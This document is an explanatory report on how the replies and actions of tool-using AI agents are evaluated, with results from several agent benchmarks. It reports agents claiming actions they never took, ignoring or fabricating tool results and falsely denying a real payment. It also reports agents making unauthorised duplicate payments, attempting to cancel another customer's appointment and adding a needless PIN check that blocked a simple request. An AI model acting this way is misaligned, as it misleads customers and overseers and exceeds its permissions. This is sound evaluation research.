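A state check would catch the cancelled flight only after the customer had lost it, and would miss a skipped safeguard if no harm resulted. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks and found at least one breach of the required procedure in 48 of them. Some breaches would matter little to a customer, such as skipping a required check on a result that turned out to be right. The shop can reasonably judge a lookup by its result, but for a refund or a courier booking it also needs to know whether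 the agent had the right order number and the customer's permission before it made the call.

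## How is a free-text reply judged?

Testers can have people rate a reply, have an LLM judge grade it against written criteria, or compare it with a reference text. Replies are harder to score than topics or function calls because an agent can word the same answer in many ways and a fluent reply can be false. LLM judges agree well with people on narrow questions, such as whether a reply gives a delivery date. They do much worse at deciding whether a whole conversation went correctly, and no method can show whether a reply is true without some record of what the agent did.

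### One reply, three methods

Suppose a customer of the invented shop asks for a refund on order 1234, and the agent replies, "Your refund has been issued." The reply is true if the refund function returned "refunded", but false if it returned "rejected" because the customer asked too late. Banerjee and colleagues give a similar example of how a helpful-sounding reply can hide damage, in which an agent claims to have issued a refund but never called the function.

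People who read only the conversation would probably pass the reply both times, since it is polite and clear and answers the request. They could tell when it was false if they also saw the function's result. But human rating is slow and expensive, and raters often disagree.

Similarity scoring takes little computation. A simple version counts the words that the reply shares with a reference text, doubles that number and divides by the total number of words in both. If the reply is "Your refund has been issued" and the reference for a successful refund is "We've sent your money back", they share only "your", so the score is 2 × 1 / (5 + 5) = 0.20. If the refund was rejected and the reference is "Your refund has not been issued", the same reply scores 2 × 5 / (5 + 6) = 0.91. The reply scores far higher when it is false than when it is true. Methods that compare meanings would handle the paraphrase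 better, but they can still rate a sentence and its opposite as similar.

An LLM judge can accept any wording that meets its criteria, but it needs the function's result for the same reason people do. These are the verdicts to expect:

| Method | Refund succeeded | Refund rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, conversation only | Pass | Pass |
| Human rating, with function results | Pass | Fail |
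| Similarity to the reference text | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| LLM judge, conversation only | Pass | Pass |
| LLM judge, with function results | Pass | Fail, if the criteria cover it |

The similarity calculation doesn't use function results, so they can affect the score only if testers write a different reference for each outcome. Testers can also combine methods, as in FunctionChat-Bench, where a person corrected the judge's mistakes.

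### A complete reply can be incorrect

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) grades a reply's completeness and correctness separately, rather than combining them in a single pass or fail. The test has 1,000 travel requests that need several function calls, and GPT-4o scores the final reply from 0 to 2 on each quality. Completeness is how much of the request the reply addresses (none, some or all), and the judge receives only the request and the reply. Correctness is how well the reply matches the function results, so the judge also receives those. "Your refund has been issued" would get 2 for completeness in both of the shop's cases, but 2 for correctness in one and 0 in the other.

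Scoring a reply only on completeness can reward made-up answers. In an example from the judge's instructions, a user asks which Paris museums are trending, and a one-line reply naming the Louvre scores 2, though the reply has nothing to support it. In another, an agent that says it can't find any information about economy class scores 0, even though that may be the honest answer.

Reply scores were also a poor guide to whether the agent had completed the task. GPT-4o completed 60.5 percent of the tasks and averaged 1.66 for completeness, while Qwen2.5-72B completed only 40.1 percent and averaged 1.80. Both averaged 1.75 for correctness. Qwen could average 1.80 only if at least 80 percent of its replies got full marks, so it must have written a "complete" reply to about 40 percent of all requests without completing the task. These models date from 2024, but any agent can write a full answer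 after a failed call.

### Does the reply match what the function returned?

A low correctness score doesn't show how the reply went wrong. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, uses four labels for different failures:

| Label | What the agent did | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | Made no valid call to the function it needed | Says "Your refund has been issued" without calling the refund function |
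| Result-Ignore | Called the function but didn't use the result | Says the same after the function returns "rejected" |
| Output-Fabrication | Called the function but added invented details | Adds a made-up reference number to a real refund |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Called a function when the question needed none | Looks up an order when the customer asks what a refund is |

The test has 1,000 single-message tasks, split equally between finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks the agent needs to call a function, and the result deliberately differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, a share-price function might return $247.83 when the price in the training data is about $180. If the reply gives a price near $180, the model hasn't used the result. The other 250 tasks are control questions, such as definitions, that the model should answer without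 a call.

After a valid call, Soni's software returned the planted value and blocked further calls, so the model had to write its answer. A fixed program and two LLM judges then each labelled the response, and the majority label was used. In the table, the first four figures are shares of the 750 tasks that need a function, and the last is a share of the control questions.

| Model | Used the result properly | Skipped the function | Ignored the result | Fabricated details | Needless call |
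|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 84.1% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
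| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.1% | 19.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.4% | 21.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5% | 18.9% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 27B | 73.5% | 24.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 71.5% | 24.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
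| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The list leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so other agents may do better.

On tasks that needed a function, failing to call it was the most common error for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. When Grok-4.3 called the function, about 98 percent of its replies used the result properly. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B performed about equally overall, but they differed in how they handled results. After a call, GPT-5.4-mini ignored the result or invented details in about 8 percent of its replies, compared with 1 percent for Qwen. A shop whose own software runs every lookup, instead of leaving that decision to the model, would therefore have reason to prefer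 Qwen.

The "skipped" figures probably include some calls to the wrong function, because both judges are instructed to apply the Tool-Skip label whenever the expected function is missing. That could explain why Llama-3.1-70B made needless calls on 78 percent of control questions yet "skipped" the function in 24 percent of the tasks that needed one. Qwen2.5-72B is about the same size and made no needless calls, so size alone doesn't explain Llama's needless calls.

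Soni left two models out of the ranking because they never made a working call, although a fault in reading the output may have contributed to this for one of them. Some of the two models' replies still named a function as the source and gave plausible values, so a rater without the call record would have no reason to doubt them.

Excluding the two Llama models, the median share of tasks in which a model ignored the function's result was 12.2 percent in finance and 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices compete with the function's result. But the figures come from the fixed program alone, which can mark a correct paraphrase as a failure. The three labellers also agreed least on finance, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

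Scores also depend on the judge. One judge's scores for proper use were about six points lower than the other's, a bigger gap than that between the fourth and twelfth models in the table. The stricter judge was a Qwen model, and it was just as strict with other Qwen models, so there is no sign that it favoured them.

The traps probably make models look worse than they would in a shop, since no model has learned the status of order 1234 in training. The test is more like a shop with an unusual policy. If the shop accepts returns for only 10 days, an agent could look up the rule and still tell the customer 30 days.

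### Replies over a whole conversation

*ToolFailBench* covers one message at a time, so it can't show what happens after a bad reply. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, ran 2,620 conversations per model with a simulated user who makes a vague request and then asks two follow-up questions. An LLM judge scores each conversation from 0 to 1 on five qualities:

- consistency, or whether the agent's claims fit the function results;
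- relevance to the request;
- efficiency;
- correctness of the final answer;
- adaptability, such as how the agent handles corrections.

The overall quality score is a weighted average of the five. The same judge model separately decides whether the agent resolved each of the three requests. Here are five of the nine models:

| Model | Consistency | Correctness | Overall quality | Requests resolved | All three resolved |
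|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 64.5% | 33.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 67.9% | 37.7% |

The nine models differ little in consistency, with scores between 0.84 and 0.92. GPT-5.4-mini has the best consistency and overall quality but resolved the second-fewest requests. The correlation between the quality and success rankings is only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-5.4-mini handled 28 percent of opening requests without calling any function to look something up, and an agent is less likely to be inconsistent when it makes fewer claims.

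In one conversation, the user wanted details of a Samsung phone, but the function never returned Samsung's entry. GPT-5.4-mini said it couldn't get the details and stopped trying. It scored 0.925 for quality but resolved none of the three requests. Opus said the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It scored 0.60 for quality and passed on all three requests. Opus's answer is more useful for a question about a phone's features, but an agent that answered a question about a delivery date this way would be making up the date.

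A false reply can also affect the rest of the conversation. GPT-OSS invented dates for three basketball games and attributed them to the league's website. The simulated user treated the dates as real, and both follow-up questions were about a game on one of them. A judge that checked only whether later replies agreed with earlier ones could miss the original error.

The judge that decides whether a request succeeded has a different limitation. It receives function results only for the current request, so in one case it labeled a customer's wallet balances fabricated when they had come from a lookup for the previous request. The answer may still have been wrong, because a newer lookup had returned an empty list. The judge also failed a correct reply from Opus about a meeting time because it contradicted the result of a function that had ignored daylight saving time.

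All nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request. Some of that drop may come from the missing evidence, but Gholami and colleagues did not measure how much.

### How often do judges and people agree?

The judge in Banerjee and colleagues' CRM-Agent-Bench has the narrower task of deciding whether the agent met each criterion, based on the user's instructions, the criteria and the agent's messages. It must quote the passage it relied on, and software checks that the quotation is real. The reply fails if it misses any criterion or contradicts itself.

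Three people checked this judge on 108 replies, with two of them rating each one:

| | Both raters passed it | Both raters failed it | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it (57) | 54 | 0 | 3 |
| Judge failed it (51) | 4 | 38 | 9 |

The raters agreed on 96 replies, and the judge matched them on 92. On the other four, the judge was too strict. The raters' 89 percent agreement is far above the 62 percent that Salesforce found for suggested replies in its earlier benchmark, perhaps because these criteria were more specific.

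Banerjee and colleagues deliberately included extra failures in the sample, so the 92 out of 96 isn't an accuracy rate for the whole benchmark. The judge had failed 47 percent of the sampled replies, compared with roughly 8 to 23 percent in the main runs, depending on the model. Most verdicts in ordinary use are passes, and the raters never jointly overturned a pass. But the sample had only 54 passes on which the raters agreed, so the true error rate among passes could still be about 5 percent.

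Neither the judge nor the raters saw any function calls or results, so they would all have passed "Your refund has been issued" whether or not it had been. The study shows that the judge assesses replies much as people do, but it can't show whether the replies are true. The benchmark relies on other checks for that. Across the main runs, 650 replies passed the judge even though the task failed.

Agreement was similar in other tests with detailed criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), the judge matched human verdicts on 96 percent of 941 grading decisions, and two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) describes a judge that grades one subgoal at a time using written notes. Its kappa with human raters was between 0.84 and 0.92 in one set of tests, though ambiguous cases counted as agreement. In *ToolTurns*,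 kappa was 0.68 for whether the agent had resolved a request and 0.53 for the five broader qualities.

Even a judge that agrees fairly well with people can shift a score. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compares its judge with the majority view of three people on 100 attempts by agents that work with images. The judge accepted only two of the 56 attempts that the majority rejected, but it rejected 12 of the 44 that the majority accepted. The judge's verdicts therefore give a success rate of 34 percent, compared with 44 percent from the majority view.

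A reference answer usually helps, at least when judges grade function calls. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared six judges' verdicts with those of a fixed scoring program. As requests became vaguer, agreement with the program fell 1.5 times as fast without a reference as with one. Without a reference, agreement on the hardest requests was between 77 and 82 percent for all six judges. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did slightly worse with the reference than without it. Detailed criteria added as much as 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent, while asking the judge to reason step by step added at most 0.3.

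Judges are least reliable when deciding whether a whole conversation went right. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 airline and shop conversations from τ²-bench and compared an LLM judge's verdicts with the benchmark's check of the final database. The judge gave the same verdict twice for 98.2 percent of conversations but agreed with the database check on only 56.2 percent. It passed one conversation that ended politely even though the agent had cancelled a booking against the airline's policy.

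Two people labelled 120 of these conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

Im's simple rule caught all 11 without a language model, by checking whether the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change. Using the rule requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change. Testers can write that down for each task, but a shop with live customers usually has no such record.

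## Where do agents fail when the test tracks the business records?

On CRM-Agent-Bench, Salesforce's public test of agents that change business records, the best of 16 systems completed 83.6 percent of tasks and the worst 64.3 percent. When an agent wrote an acceptable reply but still failed the task, it had usually left out a required operation or done it too few times. The benchmark's chart understates how many failures involve bad replies, because it counts each failure in only one category, and missing calls take priority.

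Im's rule depended only on whether a task called for a change, but Banerjee and colleagues give each task its own list of what the agent must do, must say and must leave alone. Ordinary code checks nearly everything on the list. An LLM judge, which agreed well with human raters, grades only the reply.

### What each task checks

The 555 tasks cover nine business domains, including retail, payments, travel and customer support. Some come from five CRM applications that Salesforce developed with practitioners, and the rest are adapted from a public collection of example workflows. Every task starts from a fresh copy of invented records. GPT-5-mini plays the customer and sees only the agent's messages. Each conversation lasts up to 30 turns.

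In one payments task, the customer wants to move $1,000 out of an account that holds only $180. When the agent explains the problem, the customer says they meant $50. To pass, the agent has to validate the transfer once for each amount, then carry out the $50 transfer without attempting the $1,000 one. Both accounts must also show the right balance at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did all of this.

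That task uses five of the six kinds of check:

| Check | What has to be true | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Required calls | The agent successfully made every listed call, as many times as listed | 529 |
| Arguments | The calls had the right values | 493 |
| Reply | The agent's messages meet the written criteria | 402 |
| Final state | The listed records have the right values at the end | 180 |
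| Prohibitions | The agent attempted no forbidden call and changed no protected record | 165 |
| Order | The agent made the calls in the right sequence | 164 |

Each check is worth 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the task's score is the product of the checks that the testers wrote for it:

strict success = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

A single failure therefore makes the whole task a failure. Checks that a task doesn't use have no effect.

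A required call counts only if it succeeds, but a forbidden call counts against the agent even if the business software blocks it. Extra calls don't count against the agent unless the task forbids them or they leave a checked record wrong.

### Wrong topics don't get a score

Banerjee and colleagues supply an agent with specialist parts. At every turn, the model under test picks one part, much as an Agentforce agent picks a topic. That part can reason and make function calls for up to ten rounds before it replies. It can't hand the request to another part midway, so a wrong choice lasts until the customer writes again. The model can also label a request unsafe or out of scope, which triggers a fixed refusal.

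Since nobody grades these choices, a wrong one shows up only through its effects, such as a missing call or a bad reply. If the customer's next message gets the conversation back on track, the mistake may not show up at all.

One failed run shows how indirect the evidence can be. The customer wanted only the status of an order, but the agent, Grok 4.6, unnecessarily tried to verify the customer's identity and asked for a PIN. The simulated customer was partly responsible for the failure, because it made up a PIN when the task didn't include one. The agent tried the PIN 18 times, and the software rejected it every time. The agent also looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it kept asking for the PIN instead of telling the customer. The run ended when it hit a ten-minute limit. It came from an earlier trial, not from the 16 systems in the main results. The agent made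 all the calls that the task required, with the required arguments, so those checks alone would not have revealed the unnecessary attempts to verify identity.

### How the 16 systems did

The table shows eight of the systems. The last column is the share of judged replies on tasks with a reply criterion that the LLM judge accepted.

| System | Strict success, all tasks | Strict success, customer support | Replies accepted |
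|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.3% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79.1% | 54.4% | 91.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 68.0% | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0% | 56.0% | 85.6% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 65.6% | 43.2% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% | 80.1% |

The top eight of the 16 systems score within three points of each other, too close to rank them on one run per task. They differ far more in price. Running the tested model through the whole suite cost about $16 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $191 for Claude Opus 5. Stronger models are now available, so 83.6 percent shouldn't be taken as the limit of what agents can do.

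Systems that fail the same number of tasks can fail different ones. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed 104 tasks, but all three failed the same task in only 34 cases. Some of that difference is probably chance, since a single system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Across the 16 systems, pass rates ranged from 70.3 to 89.8 percent for required calls and from 70.2 to 90.7 percent for arguments. These ranges are probably similar because an agent that never makes a call can't get its arguments right either. Pass rates for replies were a little higher, from just above 77 percent to 92.3 percent. But the three checks apply to different sets of tasks, so these ranges alone can't show which job is hardest.

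Customer support was the hardest domain for every system. Strict success there averaged 56 percent, compared with 77 percent for travel, the next hardest, and 90 percent for onboarding, the easiest. Muse Glimmer 30B did best on customer support but came 12th overall, so a business choosing a support agent by the overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one.

Banerjee and colleagues don't explain why customer support is so hard, but one reason may be the difficulty of choosing the right part of the agent. Customer support, travel and retail have the most specialist parts (11, nine and eight) and the lowest average scores. Onboarding has only two parts. But nine domains are too few to prove a link, and customer support also has the most tasks with forbidden calls, which could explain its low scores too. Grading the routes would have helped to separate these explanations.

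### When the reply is fine but the work isn't

The 16 systems made 6,432 runs on tasks with a reply criterion, and 1,490 of those runs failed. In 650 of the failures, the judge had accepted the reply, so a test that checked only replies would have missed 44 percent of the failures on these tasks.

The 650 runs often had more than one thing wrong with them:

| What else failed | Runs |
|---|---|
| A required call was missing, or made too few times | 508 |
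| Arguments | 399 |
| Order | 141 |
| A forbidden call or argument | 95 |
| Final state | 44 |
| A protected record | 3 |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Muse Glimmer 30B had almost the same strict success, but on failed tasks the judge accepted 47 of GPT-5.4 Nano's replies and 27 of Muse's. The judge rejected more of Muse's replies, so a manager reading Muse's conversations would be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

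Banerjee and colleagues also report that grading replies alone would overstate strict success by 10.5 to 11 points for four of the systems, including Muse. Part of that overstatement comes from the other 153 tasks, which have no reply criterion and so count as automatic passes, rather than from misleadingly good replies. Those tasks account for 34 of the 61 extra successes that Muse would get.

A reply that the judge accepts can be true even if the task failed. In one run, GPT-5.5 took a $40 card payment and a $60 PayPal payment, sent both receipts and awarded the right number of loyalty points, but it failed because it never wrote the two entries that the business needed in its audit log. The missing entries gave the customer no reason to complain and the judge no reason to reject the reply.

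Outright false claims seem to be a smaller problem, at least in a test of agents that handle phone calls. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) reports 1,290 failed criteria. In at least 27 of them, or 2.1 percent, an agent said something that its own record contradicted. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order. The reviewers counted only explicit contradictions, so the true share may be higher. The percentage is also a share of failed criteria, not failed tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the 650 runs.

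Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a more worrying kind of failure in a checkout task. It went like this:

1. The customer asked to pay $15.50 with PayPal. The agent took the payment, sent a receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. All four calls succeeded, and the agent correctly reported the 155 points.
2. The customer asked for timestamps and extra reference numbers, which the functions had not returned.
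3. The agent gave way under the questioning and said that it had made up the earlier result. In fact the payment was real.
4. On a later turn, the agent ran the whole checkout again. This created a second transaction and added another 155 points, for a balance of 310.

The required calls were all present and in the right order, and those checks still passed when the agent repeated the calls. The arguments were correct both times. The judge accepted the reply because the agent reported 155 points, and it found no contradiction even though the agent denied making a payment that had gone through. Only the state check failed, because the loyalty balance was not 155, as it should have been. In a live shop, the customer might well have paid twice.

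### Are missing calls really the main weakness?

In Banerjee and colleagues' failure chart, agents appear to fail most often by omitting a required call or making it too few times. This is the largest failure category for all 16 systems, ranging from 54 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 91 failures to 157 of Nemotron Super's 191. Failures attributed to the reply are much rarer, between 14 and 34 per system.

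The chart gives each failure only one label, the first that applies from this list: required calls, forbidden calls, final state, arguments, the reply, order and protected records. If an agent forgets to issue a refund and also gives the customer the wrong refund policy, the chart records the missing call but not the bad reply.

The chart undercounts bad replies because it lists each failure under only one heading. The judge rejected 86 of Nemotron Super's replies, and each of those runs counts as a failure. But the chart lists 157 of the system's 191 failures under missing calls, which leaves only 34 for every other heading. At least 52 of the 86 runs with rejected replies must therefore be listed under missing calls.

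A separate analysis avoids the fixed order by counting failures in which exactly one check failed. It covers six agents on the same 555 tasks, with a different model, GPT-6 Luna, playing the customer. There were 592 failures in 3,330 runs, and 257 of them came down to a single check:

| The only check that failed | Failures | Tasks that use the check |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 110 | 402 |
| Required calls | 86 | 529 |
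| Arguments | 24 | 493 |
| Forbidden call or argument | 20 | 136 |
| Order | 16 | 164 |
| Final state | 1 | 180 |
| Protected records | 0 | 45 |

The reply now ranks first, even though fewer tasks check it. The order of the first two also depends on the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 had 25 failures caused by the reply alone and 15 caused by a single check on its work, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had 11 and 25. A developer working on Sonnet 5 would therefore have more reason to start with the replies.

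This method is biased in the opposite direction, though, because one missing call often makes several checks fail at once. When GPT-5.5 left out the audit log call, it failed the checks on required calls, order and final state, so its run isn't among the 86. A bad reply normally fails only one check, so it is much more likely to be counted as the only failure.

The fairest comparison uses only the tasks with a reply criterion and counts a failure under both actions and replies if both were wrong. The six agents failed 469 runs of those tasks. Based on the published counts, the agent's actions (its calls, their arguments or order, the resulting records or a prohibition) were wrong in 359 of the failed runs, or 77 percent. The reply was wrong in 217, or 46 percent, and 107 runs had both problems. Wrong actions were therefore more common than wrong replies, but wrong replies were involved in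 a much larger share of failures than the chart shows.

The state check looks almost redundant here, because in 49 of the 50 runs where it failed, a check on calls, arguments or order failed too. Duplicated checkouts like Sonnet 4.6's, which only the state check catches, appear to be rare, but they are expensive, so a business would probably want to keep the check.

A developer also needs to know whether fixing the labelled fault would have rescued the task. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, looked at this directly. They disturbed requests, function descriptions, returned results or the running software in simple tasks, then traced each failure back to the earliest step that could explain it. A wrong argument, for example, might be the result of having chosen the wrong function. For 98 failures, they worked out what would happen if that step had gone right:

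| Kind of failure | Rescued by fixing the blamed step |
|---|---|
| One fault only | 48 of 48 |
| One fault that led to others | 23 of 28 |
| Several independent faults | 0 of 22 |

The first row is true almost by definition, since those failures had nothing else wrong with them. The other two rows are more useful because they show that a single label is a fairly good guide when one mistake causes the rest, but no help when the agent has made several separate mistakes.

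Zheng and colleagues also tried two repairs on GPT-5.4-mini. When requests were confusing, the model seemed to have trouble with arguments, but the tracing pointed to its choice of function. Telling it to reason carefully about arguments left its score unchanged at 21 out of 30 tasks. When function names were obscure, adding clearer names beside them raised its score from 21 to 30. That perfect score isn't surprising, because the repair largely undid the disturbance. The first result is more useful as a warning to developers that fixing the symptom may not help.

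Of the 592 failures on CRM-Agent-Bench, 335 involved more than one failed check. Some of these are probably like the missing audit entries, where two extra calls would have fixed everything. Others must involve separate mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues didn't run a repair experiment, so the number of each is unknown.

### Obeying the rules and finishing the job

On the 165 tasks with a prohibition, the 16 systems respected every prohibition in 91.2 percent of runs but passed all of the checks in only 66.8 percent. On the other 390 tasks, they passed all of the checks in 82.1 percent of runs. In nearly three quarters of the failures on tasks with a prohibition, the agent obeyed every prohibition but got something else wrong.

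High compliance can also be a sign that an agent does little, because an agent that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to make a forbidden one. Nemotron Super obeyed the prohibitions most often, at 95.2 percent, but it passed only 59.4 percent of the same tasks in full. It also made the fewest calls of any system, about two per task across the whole suite. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning made the most, nearly eight per task, and tied for the lowest compliance at 84.8 percent.

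The router can make agents look more obedient as well. Banerjee and colleagues found that in 926 of 2,176 runs (43 percent), the agent never had access to a function that its task restricted, because the router hadn't chosen a part of the agent that included it. The agent couldn't have broken the rule in those runs, so its compliance isn't evidence of restraint. Some of the other runs were also a weak test, because a few tasks forbid a function only with particular arguments, and the agent may have had a legitimate use for it.

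One field-service task did test every system. A customer asks to move appointment SA-0412 and claims to be authorised, but the appointment belongs to somebody else. All 16 systems sent the request to the scheduling part, which has a function for cancelling the existing slot. Ten tried to use it straight away, and three more tried after the customer pressed them. The three that never tried were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

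The business software blocked all 19 attempts, so the appointment stayed where it was. The 13 systems that tried still failed the task, but 12 of them passed the reply check. In a separate run of the same task, GPT-5.5 tried twice and then gave the customer an acceptable refusal. Judged only by that reply and the final records, the agent would have appeared to protect another customer's appointment correctly.

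A shop that trusts its access controls might not mind, but the agent could have used the scheduling part's lookup function to check the appointment before trying to cancel anything. The proportion comes from one task, run once per system, so it shouldn't be applied to forbidden requests in general.

### What the checks can miss

Although CRM-Agent-Bench is built around business records, only 200 of its 555 tasks check any record at the end, and those check only the values that the testers listed. In the other 355, the evidence comes from the agent's calls and replies.

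Whether the test catches an error depends on that list. It caught the duplicated checkout because the task happened to check the loyalty balance. In another payments task, an agent created three separate $55 payments and sent one receipt, and the result passed because no check counted the payments. The customer had agreed to the second payment after the agent wrongly denied making the first. The agent made the third after the customer had asked only for a receipt.

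That sequence was one of 16 in a manual audit. The auditor saw the customer's request, the business policy, and the agent's calls and their results, plus the conversation and final records where available. The auditor did not see the automatic checks' verdicts. The auditor judged eight sequences acceptable and eight unacceptable. The automatic checks matched the auditor's verdicts on 14 and passed the other two, which the auditor had rejected. One of those two contained the third $55 payment, and the other contained an extra $1 transfer that Banerjee and colleagues had added to test whether a valid checkout would still pass.

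The audit shows that a strict success can include unauthorised work if nobody wrote a check for it. The published success rates could therefore be somewhat too high, though there is no estimate of how often this happens. The result of 14 out of 16 does not establish an accuracy of 88 percent, because Banerjee and colleagues chose the cases knowing how the automatic checks had marked them. Also, 13 of the 16 were replays of saved calls instead of live conversations, and all came from payments and field service.

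Some correct work may also fail the test. Every task has at least one known solution that reaches the required result, but independent experts have not reviewed all 555 tasks. An agent that finds a sensible solution the testers didn't think of could lose marks for skipping a listed call.

All 16 systems also ran inside the same agent design, with the same parts and the same limits on each turn, so a model might do better or worse in an agent that shows it every function at once. The records are invented and the software is simulated, so agents never have to deal with the duplicate customers, half-finished migrations and other problems that build up in a real CRM system.

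## Do other enterprise tests and testing tools divide the work the same way?

Most other tests and tools don't divide the work this way. Salesforce's tool for testing Agentforce agents does, giving separate results for topics, function calls and replies, like the company's CRM Agent Benchmark. Microsoft's tools don't score topics, but use an LLM to judge whether the agent understood the request. Three research tests from 2025 also don't score topics, and two of them leave out either calls or replies as well.

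Those research tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The results still show which failures each kind of score detects.

### Right decisions with the wrong calls

*AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) tested six models on two office workflows for the software company ServiceNow. In the simpler one, the agent has eight functions and decides whether an employee can take time off. In the other, it has 31 functions and either handles a customer's request or passes it to a person. Each workflow has 60 requests, which the agent handles without talking to anyone.

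An attempt succeeds only if three things are right, each worth 1 or 0:

success = right functions × right arguments × right final decision

The agent must call every required function with the correct arguments. It may look up extra information but not make extra changes. Bogavelli and colleagues include the calls because a correct decision to approve leave is no use if the agent never records it or records it for the wrong employee.

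Each model ran in 18 agent designs. Some designs gave one agent all the functions, while others had a coordinator that passed work to specialist agents. GPT-4.1 had the best success rate on time off, at 70.8 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best on customer requests, at 35.3 percent.

The separate figures show how often an agent can decide correctly without calling the right functions. On customer requests, GPT-4.1 with ordinary function calling and specialist agents reached the right decision in 97 to 99 percent of attempts but called the right functions in only 16 to 28.5 percent. At least two-thirds of its attempts therefore combined a right decision with wrong calls. Its rate of missing required functions was 56.5 to 70 percent, so leaving out a step was a common fault, as it was on CRM-Agent-Bench.

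Bogavelli and colleagues recommend specialist agents for businesses that care more about the final decision than the exact calls. This approach could suit an agent that advises staff but would be a poor choice for one that must carry out the decision itself.

An agent may also call the wrong function because of another mistake. In its best time-off design, GPT-4.1 chose the right functions in 71.9 percent of attempts and succeeded in 70.8 percent, so nearly every failure involved the wrong functions. But that design included two "thinking tools", which return whatever the model writes and so give it somewhere to count days or compare them with the employee's leave balance. Without them, it chose the right functions in only 53.3 percent of attempts. Many of the extra errors probably came from mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic. For example, an agent that miscounts the days may reject a request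 that it should approve, and so call the wrong function.

AgentArch doesn't score replies. Its coordinator chooses a specialist much as an Agentforce agent chooses a topic, but Bogavelli and colleagues don't score that choice either.

### When only the answer counts

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) extends CRMArena, an earlier Salesforce test limited to customer service. It has 19 tasks in service, sales and price quotation, which use invented records for two companies, one that sells to businesses and one that sells to consumers. The agent has two functions, and both only search the records.

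The test scores the agent's final answer, not its calls. It requires an exact match for answers such as a record's ID, and scores longer written answers by the words they share with a reference. A bad search, a misread record and a failure to ask for a missing detail can all produce the same wrong answer, so the score doesn't show which error occurred.

Each task comes in two versions. In the single-turn version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user reveals the details gradually, so the agent often has to ask for them. These are the success rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first in three of the four settings and within half a point of first in the other:

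| Company | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to businesses | 54.1% | 35.1% |
| Sells to consumers | 58.3% | 30.0% |

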